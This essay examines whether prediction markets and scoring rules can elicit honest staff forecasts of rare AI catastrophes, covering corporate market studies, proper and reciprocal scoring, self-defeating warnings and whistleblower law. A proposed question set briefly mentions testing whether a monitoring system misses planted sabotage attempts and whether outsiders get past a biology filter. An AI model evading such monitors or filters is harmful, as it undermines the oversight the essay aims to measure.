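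Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared the markets' errors with those of company experts. They report improvements of up to 25% in the published paper and give the separate results in the draft. The table shows the average squared error, as the Brier score does.

| Company | What employees forecast | Whose forecast they competed with | Market's error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Weekly car sales | The official sales forecaster | 26% lower | 0.104 |
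| Google | Demand for products | Experts who set the ranges for betting | 27% lower | 0.00004 |
| Koch | Economic figures, in several ranges | Experts who set the ranges | 8% lower | 0.002 |
| Koch | Economic figures, above or below a threshold | Experts who set the threshold | 9% lower | 0.002 |

Ford's market had the hardest benchmark to beat, an official forecast that the company used to plan production. But the p-value of 0.104 means that if the market and the forecaster were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The data covered only six vehicle models over 13 weeks. The Google and Koch results are much less likely to be due to chance, but the experts there were only choosing ranges for a betting game and may have taken less care.

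Most prices were also fairly well calibrated, though at Google and Koch, events that traders priced below 20% happened slightly more often than the prices implied.

Ford's market on new features was inaccurate. Features that traded near 50%, because employees were divided about them, almost never won enough support from the focus groups. Ford changed the rules after about two weeks, so it is unknown whether the traders would have improved with practice.

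### Optimism about their own projects

Google's traders were too optimistic, especially about deadlines. Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimate that when contracts on projects finishing on time traded at 50%, the projects met their deadlines only about 25% of the time. Traders showed no statistically significant optimism about product quality or demand, and they were slightly pessimistic about outside news. Koch's traders, who forecast only outside events, showed almost no bias. Employees apparently forecast worst on matters they could control, which is a problem for a company that wants to know whether its own safeguards will work.

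Some of the optimism may have been deliberate. Members of a project's team and their friends made about 10% of the trades and tended to bet on success. They may have wanted management to think well of the project, or they may have believed in it. Newly hired employees were also more optimistic than their colleagues, especially about deadlines and demand. Most had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest they mistook the company's targets for forecasts. New employees have less to gain from defending someone else's deadline, so inexperience probably explains at least part of the bias.

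Google's share price also affected traders' forecasts. On the day after a 2% rise in the shares, they priced good outcomes three to four percentage points higher than usual, but the effect was gone a day later. If the shares had risen because of good news about the projects, the higher prices in the prediction market should have lasted, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute the effect to a change of mood across the company.

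This finding suggests that a developer should survey its staff over several weeks rather than on a single day, which would average out some of the effect of mood. Nobody knows how a swing ten times the size of Google's 2%, like the fall in Anthropic's shares just after its listing, would affect answers about risk. The finding does not show that employees with large shareholdings forecast less honestly, because employees who gain from a rise in the share price are still richer two days later.

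Large shareholdings could also weaken employees' incentive to forecast accurately. By the earlier calculation, a high estimate could cost a shareholder an expected few thousand dollars, while the prize for trading well is perhaps $100. A developer could measure the effect by comparing how employees with large and small unvested holdings trade on the same question.

The optimism in Google's market had more or less disappeared by the end of the period. Experienced traders, and those who had done well before, profited by betting against the prevailing errors, and traders who lost tended to stop. Long-serving programmers at headquarters, who knew the company well but mostly had no stake in the project concerned, were less optimistic and more successful than other traders. But Google settled its contracts every quarter, so employees could learn within months that deadlines slip. A market on an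 event that has never happened would not give them that feedback.

### Why managers seldom used the forecasts

Google displayed prices from its first prediction market, Prophit, on the home page of its internal website. The contracts covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly goals. Cowgill and Zitzewitz describe one clear success. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive, and employees were betting heavily that it would fail again. "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company," an executive joked at a staff meeting. Management changed its plans and made the hire that quarter.

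Anyone who had bet against the hire that quarter lost, although their pessimism had helped bring the hire about. Employees would also lose if they bet that a safeguard will fail and thereby persuade the company to repair it. A company could cancel all trades on a question if managers act on the price, so that forecasters don't lose their bets by giving a useful warning. But then they would gain nothing from the warning either, and someone would have to decide whether the managers had acted because of the market.

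Dan Schwarz, a former Google engineer, writes in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* that the organisers of Google's market, Prophit, had hoped to open it to the public, but the law and politics of online gambling in the US stopped them, and the company abandoned the project in 2011. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* adds that the founders had left and nobody quite knew what to do with the project.

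In 2020 Schwarz created a successor, Gleangen. By the end of 2021, more than 10,000 employees had made over 175,000 predictions on it, according to *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (Schwarz and Taylor, 2021). Schwarz and Taylor called the market "fairly accurate" on its first 200 probability questions, which they sorted by price into ten groups averaging about 20 questions each. Such a test provides little evidence about accuracy at small probabilities, because if 20 events each have a 5% chance, one should happen on average, but none or two would be unremarkable.

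The Google employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten saw no evidence that senior managers paid much attention to Gleangen when making decisions. Its most popular use was guessing when staff would have to return to the office. Managers had apparently taken more interest in Prophit. Harrison (2008) reported in *Google Gets Answers as Staff Bets on GMail, `Star Wars' Success* that they referred to its results in strategy meetings.

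In an essay shared on Hacker News, Schwarz says he thinks the organisers often asked the wrong questions. Gleangen's organisers asked whether Google would add language models to Gmail by spring 2023, while executives wanted to know whether Microsoft would add them to Outlook. Forecasts of Google's own progress also drew the organisers into what Schwarz calls the "moral mazes" of management, because a low price implied that some manager was failing. Forecasts about a competitor don't embarrass anyone at the company, but a developer that wants to forecast the safety of its own models can't avoid the problem by asking about competitors.

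Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers closed or restricted a market after it forecast trouble with a project. One of the projects, which they could not name, became a well-known debacle. They suggest that executives may not want anyone to measure a project's quality before customers do, may already know about the problem and want to keep it from the rest of the staff, or may think that optimistic employees work harder.

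Marginal Revolution publicised the study in *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015). According to Information Transfer Economics (2015), the economist Robin Hanson replied that this depended on what one meant by "worked", because the companies had discontinued their markets. Companies drop internal projects for many reasons, including the departure of the people who started them, but accurate forecasts evidently weren't enough to make managers keep paying for the markets.

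Schwarz later reached a similar conclusion about forecasting in general. He writes in Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) that the public forecasting site Metaculus has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years, with little effect on institutions. He used to work at Metaculus and now runs a company that sells AI forecasting, so he has a commercial reason to judge older methods inadequate.

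### Forecasting inside AI developers

Kubinec writes in *Prediction markets*, citing the news site The Information, that Google and Anthropic both have internal markets where employees bet play money on things like when a team will finish a project. Google's market, Gleangen, also had at least one question about AI, on how many parameters (adjustable numbers) the next version of Google's language model LaMDA would have.

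Neither company appears to have published a list of its questions. It is not publicly known whether employees have bet on a safety test, a capability threshold or the chance of a serious incident, or whether anyone who approves a release has looked at the market's prices. Such questions may exist, since companies have good reason to keep them confidential. Anthropic's staff surveys are still the best-documented internal forecasts at an AI developer in 2025 and 2026, and Anthropic has not described any reward for accurate answers.

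One fault METR found in the survey about Claude Opus 4.6 was that it grouped together all answers below 50%. A prediction market could have fixed this, because its price would have distinguished a 1% chance from a 40% chance. The company could also have settled the contract after three months and seen who was right.

To settle it, though, someone would have had to decide whether the model could replace a junior researcher, and colleagues already disagreed about what that meant. Schwarz told Collier, in *Behind the scenes*, that writing good questions is one of the main bottlenecks in forecasting. A user in the Hacker News discussion described a Metaculus question on AI progress that asked for the best score on one language test. Researchers stopped reporting scores on that test, so forecasters ended up predicting the test's popularity rather than AI progress. Schwarz also said that even the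 best forecasts about the future of AI are not much better than chance. A market would reward employees for honesty, but it might still give the company a poor estimate.

### Bets outside the company

Employees can also bet real money on outside markets. The Information reported in December 2025 that four accounts on the betting site Polymarket had made a combined total of over $13,000 by predicting when OpenAI would release a new model. The bets raised suspicions that the winners had inside knowledge. Kubinec doubted it, asking why anyone would risk a job at OpenAI for a few thousand dollars. But the sums can be much larger. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* reported that US authorities charged a Google engineer with fraud in May 2026 for allegedly betting on the company's confidential search data. PhoneArena's *How a Google engineer turned internal Google data into a $1.2 million*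 put his profit at $1.2 million.

Many companies forbid staff from trading shares on confidential information, and The Information reported that more of them were extending these rules to prediction markets. OpenAI has fired an employee over such trades, according to a headline in The Information.

Rules against betting in outside markets stop employees from profiting from company secrets and from having a stake in the company's delays. A safety tester who has bet $10,000 at even odds that a launch will be late gains $10,000 by finding a reason to delay it, and colleagues could dismiss the tester's honest warnings as an attempt to win the bet. But under these rules, an employee who thinks the company is too optimistic can bet on that view only in the internal market, where the prizes are small.

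### Betting on the next launch

A developer could ask its staff to bet on whether a model will pass its safety tests by the planned launch date. Few employees would know enough to trade, and confidentiality might exclude many of the others. Koch's results suggest that a small group can forecast well, but the 57 traders in the study averaged about 220 trades each on outside events over nearly five years. Schwarz found that higher trading volume in public markets was associated with greater accuracy only when the markets lasted at least 90 days.

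Anonymity is also hard to keep in a small market. If six people know that a safeguard failed a test this morning, and the price falls from 0.80 to 0.40 by lunchtime, their manager has only six people to suspect. Publishing a weekly average price would hide the timing, but the company would then learn of the problem later. Traders at Google had limited anonymity in any case. Cowgill and Zitzewitz used the company's records to match trades to employees' jobs, projects and friends, and Google published the names of the best traders, which would have exposed a pessimist who was consistently right.

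Managers may try to influence the price as well as read it. The software at Ford and Koch used a formula devised by Hanson. A trader who moves the price from *p*₀ to *p*₁ receives the following amounts, where *k* sets the scale of the bets and a negative amount is a loss:

If the event happens: *k* × ln(*p*₁/*p*₀)

If it does not: *k* × ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))

Suppose *k* is 100 tokens, the current price implies a 40% chance that the launch will be on time, and a team leader privately agrees. If the leader pushes the price up to 80%, they will gain 69 tokens if the launch is on time and lose 110 if it is late, an expected loss of 38. A colleague who pushes the price back to 40% can expect to gain those 38 tokens. In theory, then, manipulation gives other employees an incentive to correct the price.

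If prizes are small, the colleague may not bother to contradict the boss. If 1,000 tokens are worth $50 in prizes, the team leader pays about $1.90 to make the launch look on schedule, and the colleague earns about $1.90 for correcting the price. Larger prizes would give the colleague more reason to act, but they would also give employees more reason to interfere with the outcome. An engineer who had bet against a deadline could work slowly, and a tester who had bet that a model would pass could test it less thoroughly.

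Schwarz says that people who have studied corporate markets have found no evidence of manipulation. Cowgill and Zitzewitz's conclusion was somewhat less favorable, since they thought strategic betting probably contributed to the optimism in Google's markets. Neither view is based on a market about a launch worth billions of dollars. A company could bar testers from betting on their own tests, but it would then lose the traders who know the most.

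Securities law also complicates prediction markets at companies with public shareholders. Google kept its market away from the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. Its chief economist, Hal Varian, said in an interview quoted by Astral Codex Ten that everyone who sees the price of such a contract becomes an insider. Anthropic has faced the same problem since its stock market listing. It could limit its prediction market to a small group and forbid members to trade its shares while a question is open. Employees waiting to sell shares might then refuse to join, and managers could more easily identify the remaining traders.

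## Can a forecast of a rare catastrophe be scored?

A company can reward good forecasts of a launch date because the date arrives and everyone sees who was right. It could use the same scoring formulas for forecasts of a rare catastrophe, and in theory they would reward employees for reporting their honest estimates. But because such a catastrophe usually won't happen during an employee's career, the best score would usually go to whoever gave the lowest number.

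### Why honesty earns the best expected score

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. The Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, is proper. Suppose an employee believes that an event has probability *p* and reports *q*. The penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it does not, so the expected penalty is

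*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The employee cannot change the last term, and the one before it is zero only when *q* = *p*.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 10% for an event that happens scores ln 0.1, or about −2.3. The expected score is

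*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

Its slope, *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), is zero only when *q* = *p*, so honesty is again the best policy.

The Brier score and the log score treat small probabilities differently. If the true risk is 1%, a forecaster who says zero has the same expected Brier score as one who says 2%. Under the log score, a forecaster who says zero receives an infinite penalty if the event happens. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that the log score may be the right choice when overconfidence could lead to deaths.

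A company can also undermine a proper score by how it converts scores into bonuses. A bonus has to rise in proportion to the score, as MacKay (2025) explains in *Who has the best probabilities?* If only the winner gets a prize, forecasters in second or third place near the end do best by exaggerating, because only a risky forecast can put them in front. When MacKay was leading his mathematics department's World Cup forecasting contest, he did the opposite and made his last few forecasts more cautious than his calculations to protect his lead.

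### How long the evidence takes

Suppose the true risk of a catastrophe is 1% a year. Ruth says 1% and Omar says 0.1%.

| Log score | Ruth (1%) | Omar (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| In a year without a catastrophe | −0.010 | −0.001 |
| In a year with one | −4.6 | −6.9 |
| Expected, given the true risk | −0.056 | −0.070 |

Omar scores better in 99% of years. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so he will probably also have the better record after ten years, when the company decides whom to promote.

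Ruth's expected advantage is about 0.014 a year. If the years are independent, the difference between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of the odds the evidence gives for one over the other. Odds of 20 to 1 need a difference of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes 213 years on average to reach. Even after 213 years, there is a 12% chance that no catastrophe has happened, in which case the evidence favours Omar by about seven to one.

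Seismologists can shorten the wait by forecasting for many places at once, whereas AI developers have only one world to observe. Even so, seismologists need a large number of places. Serafini and colleagues considered 10,000 map squares, with one forecast giving each square a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and a rival forecast giving a third of that. The data would favour the higher forecast only if more than 12 squares had earthquakes, and the lower one only if fewer than two did. If the higher forecast were exactly right, the chance of more than 12 squares having earthquakes would be only about one in five.

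Managers may make things worse by checking forecasts only after something has gone wrong. Even the most skilful forecasters can look bad under this practice, according to *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), and *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that it rewards people for exaggerating. Suppose a company scores every forecast that precedes a disaster but only a fraction *w* of the others. Under either score, the best report is

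*q* = *p*/(*p* + *w*(1 − *p*))

If a company scores every forecast that is followed by a catastrophe but only a fraction *w* of the others, employees can improve their expected scores by exaggerating the risk. With *w* = 0.1, an employee who believes the risk is 1% gets the best expected score by reporting 9.2%. If the company never scores forecasts when no catastrophe follows, the best report is 100%. The company can remove this incentive by setting a date for scoring each forecast in advance and keeping to it.

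### When nobody can collect the reward

MacKay describes a proper score designed for rare disasters. An earthquake forecaster who reports a probability *q* gives up that share of their pay, so a forecast of 10% costs them a tenth of it. If an earthquake happens, they also pay a penalty of −ln *q* times their normal pay. If the true probability is *p*, their expected reward, as a multiple of normal pay, is *p* ln *q* + 1 − *q*, which is highest when *q* = *p*. A forecaster who wrongly says one in a million saves money almost every time but pays a heavy penalty after an earthquake.

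That threat works only if the forecaster expects to be around to pay, and to care about the money. Let *v* be the value of a given reward after the catastrophe, as a fraction of its normal value. Under the ordinary log score, the employee now wants to maximise

*vp* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

The best report is

*q* = *vp*/(*vp* + 1 − *p*)

If an employee believes the risk is *p* = 10% and *v* = 0.1, the report that maximises their expected reward is about 1.1%. If *v* = 0, it is zero, however worried the employee is. The Brier score gives the same results. When the risk is small, the best report is roughly *v* times the belief, so with *v* = 0.1, Ruth, who believes the risk is about 1%, would maximise her expected reward by saying 0.1%, just like Omar.

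The reward's value after a catastrophe, as a fraction of its value otherwise (*v*), depends on the catastrophe and the form of the reward. Cash in an outside account would keep most of its value after a $100 billion cyberattack, but shares in the company responsible might not. After extinction, the reward would be worth nothing. If everyone had the same known *v* above zero, the company could divide the reported odds by *v* to recover the odds the employee believes. In practice *v* differs from person to person, and when it is zero, the employee's best report is zero whatever they believe, so the company can't recover the belief from the report.

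Paying in advance gets around the problem but measures small risks badly. The company could lend an employee $1,000 now and ask for repayment in ten years if no catastrophe has happened. Leaving interest aside, someone who puts the risk at 10% would agree to repay up to $1,111, and someone who puts it at 1% would agree to repay up to $1,010. The difference amounts to less than one percentage point of interest a year, so employees' answers would depend mostly on whether they need to borrow money.

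### Warnings that prevent what they predict

The standard theory of scoring assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. An AI developer deliberately violates this assumption because it asks about risks in order to reduce them.

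Suppose a safeguard has a 20% chance of failing, a repair would cut that to 1%, and the company makes the repair if an employee reports a risk of 10% or more. No report can then be accurate. A report of 20% leads to the repair, which lowers the risk to 1%, while a report of 1% leaves the risk at 20%. The employee gets the best expected Brier score by reporting exactly 10%, even though they don't believe the risk is 10% with or without the repair.

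The problem remains if the company responds gradually. Suppose the risk is 20% minus half the figure the employee reports. A report of 13.3% would be accurate, because the risk would fall to that level. But the employee expects a better Brier score from reporting 22.5%, because the higher report prompts more repairs, which cut the risk to 8.75%, and rarer events are easier to score well on. The employee therefore earns more by exaggerating, even though the score is proper in the usual sense.

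*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every strictly proper score, there are cases where the forecast affects the outcome and the best-scoring report is inaccurate. In the paper's simulations, that report was often more than five to ten percentage points from the truth. The paper also shows how to design scores that keep the error small, but only for yes-or-no events and when the forecast has limited influence on the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper scores can reward experts for manipulating the world. A tester might do this in a fairly harmless way, by prompting extra repairs, or in a worse way, by predicting a failure and then neglecting to prevent it.

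### Scoring nearer events

A company can avoid the long wait by scoring forecasts of smaller events that might be steps toward a catastrophe, such as outsiders defeating a safeguard, but it needs many such forecasts. MacKay compares someone who knows the true probabilities with someone whose forecasts are off by ten percentage points, on events with an even chance of happening. The worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of getting the better score over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) used 1,417 questions to detect differences as small as 0.004 in the Brier score.

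Some larger events would also be informative. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035.

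The outcome of a smaller event may still do little to settle the argument about extinction, because two people can agree about that event and disagree a thousandfold about what follows. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this with 22 people in two groups. The group worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions, answerable by 2030, that would change their minds the most. Answering one of the best questions they found could be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

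A question's wording can also exclude a relevant event. The 2026 survey asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government blocked foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but this did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

### Conditional forecasts

A company can deal with self-defeating warnings by asking for a separate forecast for each option. For example, it can ask for the chance of a serious incident if it launches in June with the present filter, and the chance if it waits until August for a better one.

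A company can score only the forecast for the option it takes. An employee who dislikes a planned June launch can say that it carries a 60% risk, and if the company then waits until August, nobody will test that figure. If a company always takes the option that looks best, even a proper scoring rule may not reward honesty, as *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains. One known solution is to choose at random, with some chance of picking each option. The company might launch in June 1% of the time regardless of the forecasts, and multiply the scores for June by 100 when it does. But nobody should release a model they believe is dangerous just to keep forecasters honest, so random choice is acceptable only between options that all look safe, such as two good filters. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a way to avoid random choice by making several forecasters compete for a fixed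 total reward, though colleagues who want the same launch might cooperate instead.

Even honest conditional forecasts can mislead a manager who wants to know what a delay would achieve. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and the company delays 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the others. Delay halves the chance of an incident, from 20% to 10% for a dangerous model and from 1% to 0.5% for a safe one. Incidents would still follow about 5% of delayed launches and 1.5% of prompt ones, so delay would seem to triple the risk, because the company is much more likely to delay dangerous models.

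Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe the same problem with mask mandates, which governments are more likely to impose when many people are dying. They recommend asking forecasters to imagine that the policy takes effect immediately and everything else stays the same. That is the right question for a manager, but nobody can observe the answer, so the company needs a way to score forecasts without an outcome.

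### Predicting other people's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring is one way to score a forecast of a rare catastrophe. Organisers divide forecasters with good records into two groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other group to try hard to be accurate has an incentive to do the same.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can agree on a wrong answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people asked how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, who win a prize only if their answers match. They win if they all do careful modelling and say 500 million, but also if they all do no work and say zero. Zero stops being a safe answer if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the work. At an AI developer, the obvious answer to agree on is the grade in the company's last risk report.

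Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using private information. Karger and colleagues reply that large groups will usually find the same facts. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But if the fact is a confidential test result that each has a 1% chance of hearing about, that chance rises to about 61%. An employee who is the only one to know that a safeguard has failed would then expect to get the best score by ignoring it.

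Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, for the end of the month. They told one group that the most accurate forecasters by Brier score would win $100, a second that the prizes would go to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third that winners would be drawn at random. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with random prizes. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (−0.51 against −0.61) but better than random prizes (−0.32).

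People can forecast about as well when the target is an expert panel's opinion as when it is the truth, at least on everyday questions with plenty of public data. None of the study's questions was about a rare disaster, and no participant was forecasting the safety of their employer's product. The participants also had good reason to trust the panel, which was more accurate than they were.

A later design replaces the second group with a single well-informed person. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023), forecasters answer one at a time after seeing all the earlier answers, and the market has a fixed chance of closing after each answer. If that chance is 5%, the market lasts for 20 forecasts on average. Most forecasters are paid according to how much closer they moved the forecast to the final one, which stands in for the truth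 because the last forecaster has seen the most evidence. The last few get a flat fee.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters start from the same beliefs and have independent evidence. Twenty employees who have read the same test report do not have independent evidence. If they expect the last forecaster to defer to the chief executive, they will predict the chief executive's opinion, like the yes-men Prendergast describes.

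In Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. Answers score higher when they are more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of staff say that a model is too dangerous to launch, while the typical prediction was 15%. Those who said so score ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69, and the rest score ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. People tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so they expect others to underestimate how common it is and expect to score best by answering honestly.

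Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Frank and others in which Bayesian truth serum made answers to online surveys more honest. But participants can all give the same safe answer and predict that everyone else will. Srinivasan and colleagues note that tests of such methods have had mixed results, depending partly on whether participants could settle on an uninformative answer. Even when truth serum works, it reveals only what staff believe, and Bénabou's model of denial suggests that they may sincerely believe something comforting.

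### Judging reasons and combining experts

A company can also judge the argument for an estimate. METR did this when it found Anthropic's survey inadequate, without waiting to see whether the model caused harm. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes testing how well forecasters predict other people's judgments of which explanations are insightful, which questions are revealing and which policies would reduce the risk. Such methods give an employee who warns of a catastrophe a chance of recognition even if the company heeds the warning and nothing happens. But reviewers can mistake fluent writing for good reasoning, and they may overlook the same things the employee did. Hiding the employee's name and job from reviewers would at least stop them from favouring senior staff.

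Structured expert elicitation combines estimates under fixed rules, and engineers have used it for decades to study risks such as nuclear accidents. In a version developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts first estimate quantities whose true values the organisers know. For each quantity, they give a low, a middle and a high figure. They choose the low and high figures so that they think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the range and a 5% chance of being above it. Over 20 questions, about two true values should fall outside an expert's range. If eight do, the expert is overconfident and has little or no influence on the final estimate.

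Forecasters often divide a catastrophe into steps so that they can estimate several larger probabilities instead of one tiny one. A one-in-10,000 risk might consist of four steps, each with a 10% chance given the steps before it. Staff can practise on probabilities of that size, but errors at each step multiply. If employees report half the probability they believe at each of five steps, the final estimate will be 32 times too low. The method also assumes that people who do well on the test questions will do well at forecasting the catastrophe.

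### The tournament on existential risk

The best test of that assumption so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures for extinction from AI come from this tournament, where the median AI expert's estimate was about eight times the median superforecaster's. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives median estimates for extinction from any cause of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

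The institute paid participants for persuading others, but few changed their minds. Those who were best at predicting other participants' views gave lower estimates of every risk, so reciprocal scoring would have favoured the optimists, though they were not necessarily right about extinction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people who were especially worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. The same people made extreme forecasts only over the long range.

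A survey of the public that accompanied the tournament suggests that very small probabilities are hard to measure. A reader noted in a comment on the announcement that people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but thought it would be smaller among experts and superforecasters. Even if the effect were a thousandth as large among employees of an AI developer, the format could change their answers a thousandfold.

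By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

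Accuracy on these questions barely correlated with beliefs about long-run risk, so the scores were no reason to trust either the worried or the unworried participants more. With only 38 questions, luck could have hidden a real link. If luck explained 70% of the variation in participants' scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would have appeared as about 0.16. The individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, which would have given Omar a good score too.

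The institute's newer panel asks experts to forecast catastrophe under different conditions. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. Everyone will know by 2030 which condition applied, so the disagreement about the pace of progress can be settled even if the forecasts of catastrophe cannot be scored.

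The panel's forecasts of AI progress may still be too low. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year, the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

The answers to some of the panel's questions depend on its members' own opinions. An early question asked what share of the panel would eventually describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid, and the institute first reported the responses as probabilities. It corrected its report after readers objected, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. The predicted share of the panel choosing an outcome can be very different from the probability of that outcome. Someone who is certain that progress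 will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25% for rapid while believing the chance of rapid progress is zero.

### A forecasting programme for one developer

A developer could combine the best of these methods. For example, it could pick 40 technical employees at random and add 20 outside forecasters who own none of its shares and have signed confidentiality agreements. An outside organisation would write half the questions and keep every answer sealed until all 60 people had replied.

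| Type of question | Example | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer event | Will outside testers get past the new biology filter within 30 days of release? | Log score, paid in cash |
| Test of a saved copy | Would the present monitoring system, left unchanged, miss more than one in 50 planted sabotage attempts? | Log score, paid in cash |
| Launch risk | If the company launches this model in June with its present safeguards, will it cause at least 1,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage within a year? | Flat fee, comparison with the outsiders, and anonymous review of the reasons |

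A forecast that a monitoring system will fail can prompt the company to repair it, which may prevent the failure and make the forecast hard to score. If the company saves a copy of the system first, it can repair the live version at once and still test the old one offline to see whether the forecasters were right.

The programme has 200 paid questions a year, mostly about events with a 5% to 50% chance of happening. Each question pays $50 plus $100 times the log score, and forecasters must give a probability between 1% and 99%, which limits the loss on any question. The company offers no prizes for coming first, and it carries losses forward because cancelling them would encourage people with poor scores to gamble.

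Saying 5% when the true chance is 10% costs a forecaster only about $2 a question, or $410 a year. But the error shows up quickly. If the questions are independent, it takes about 145 questions on average to produce odds of 20 to 1 against that forecaster, compared with 213 years for Ruth and Omar.

For the launch question, forecasters state the risk both as a percentage and as odds, and explain any mismatch. Half of them estimate the chance that the harm will happen, and the other half estimate the chance that it won't. Employees also predict the outsiders' median estimate, and outsiders predict the employees'. Suppose the employees' median is 0.02%, the outsiders' is 0.5%, and the employees predicted the outsiders' figure correctly. The employees knew that the outsiders would disagree with them, and reviewers can ask what evidence explains the difference. The company reports the full range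 of answers to its board, and the number of people who declined to answer.

The programme's greatest weakness is that employees know which question affects the launch. They can answer 200 paid questions honestly, earn a reputation for accuracy and still understate the launch risk. Larger payments would not easily fix this, even if the launch question had an outcome to score. Suppose each extra percentage point of reported risk costs an employee $100 in expected share value. Under the earlier model of shading, the company would have to pay $500,000 times the Brier score to limit the understatement to one percentage point, because even at that rate a one-point error costs the employee only $50. This conflict of interest is the main reason to include outsiders who hold no shares, although they know less about the model.

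The 200 questions are also unlikely to be independent, since one flaw in a model can cause many failures. If the average correlation between outcomes is just 0.05, the 200 questions provide about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the year's scores would reveal only large errors. Managers could also drop questions they expect to go badly. The outside organisation should therefore give the board a list of every question it proposed, including the ones the company refused to ask.

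## What protects an employee who reports an unwelcome number?

A forecasting programme works only if employees believe they won't be fired for an unwelcome answer. Most American employers can dismiss staff for almost any reason. Whistleblower laws are the main exception, but most of them protect people who report lawbreaking. An employee who says "I think there is a 3% chance that this model causes a catastrophe within a year" has not reported a crime, because a company can usually take that risk legally.

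### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees even when nobody has broken a law. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Act sets no minimum probability, so an honest estimate of 3% can qualify, but no court appears to have decided how small a chance is still "material".

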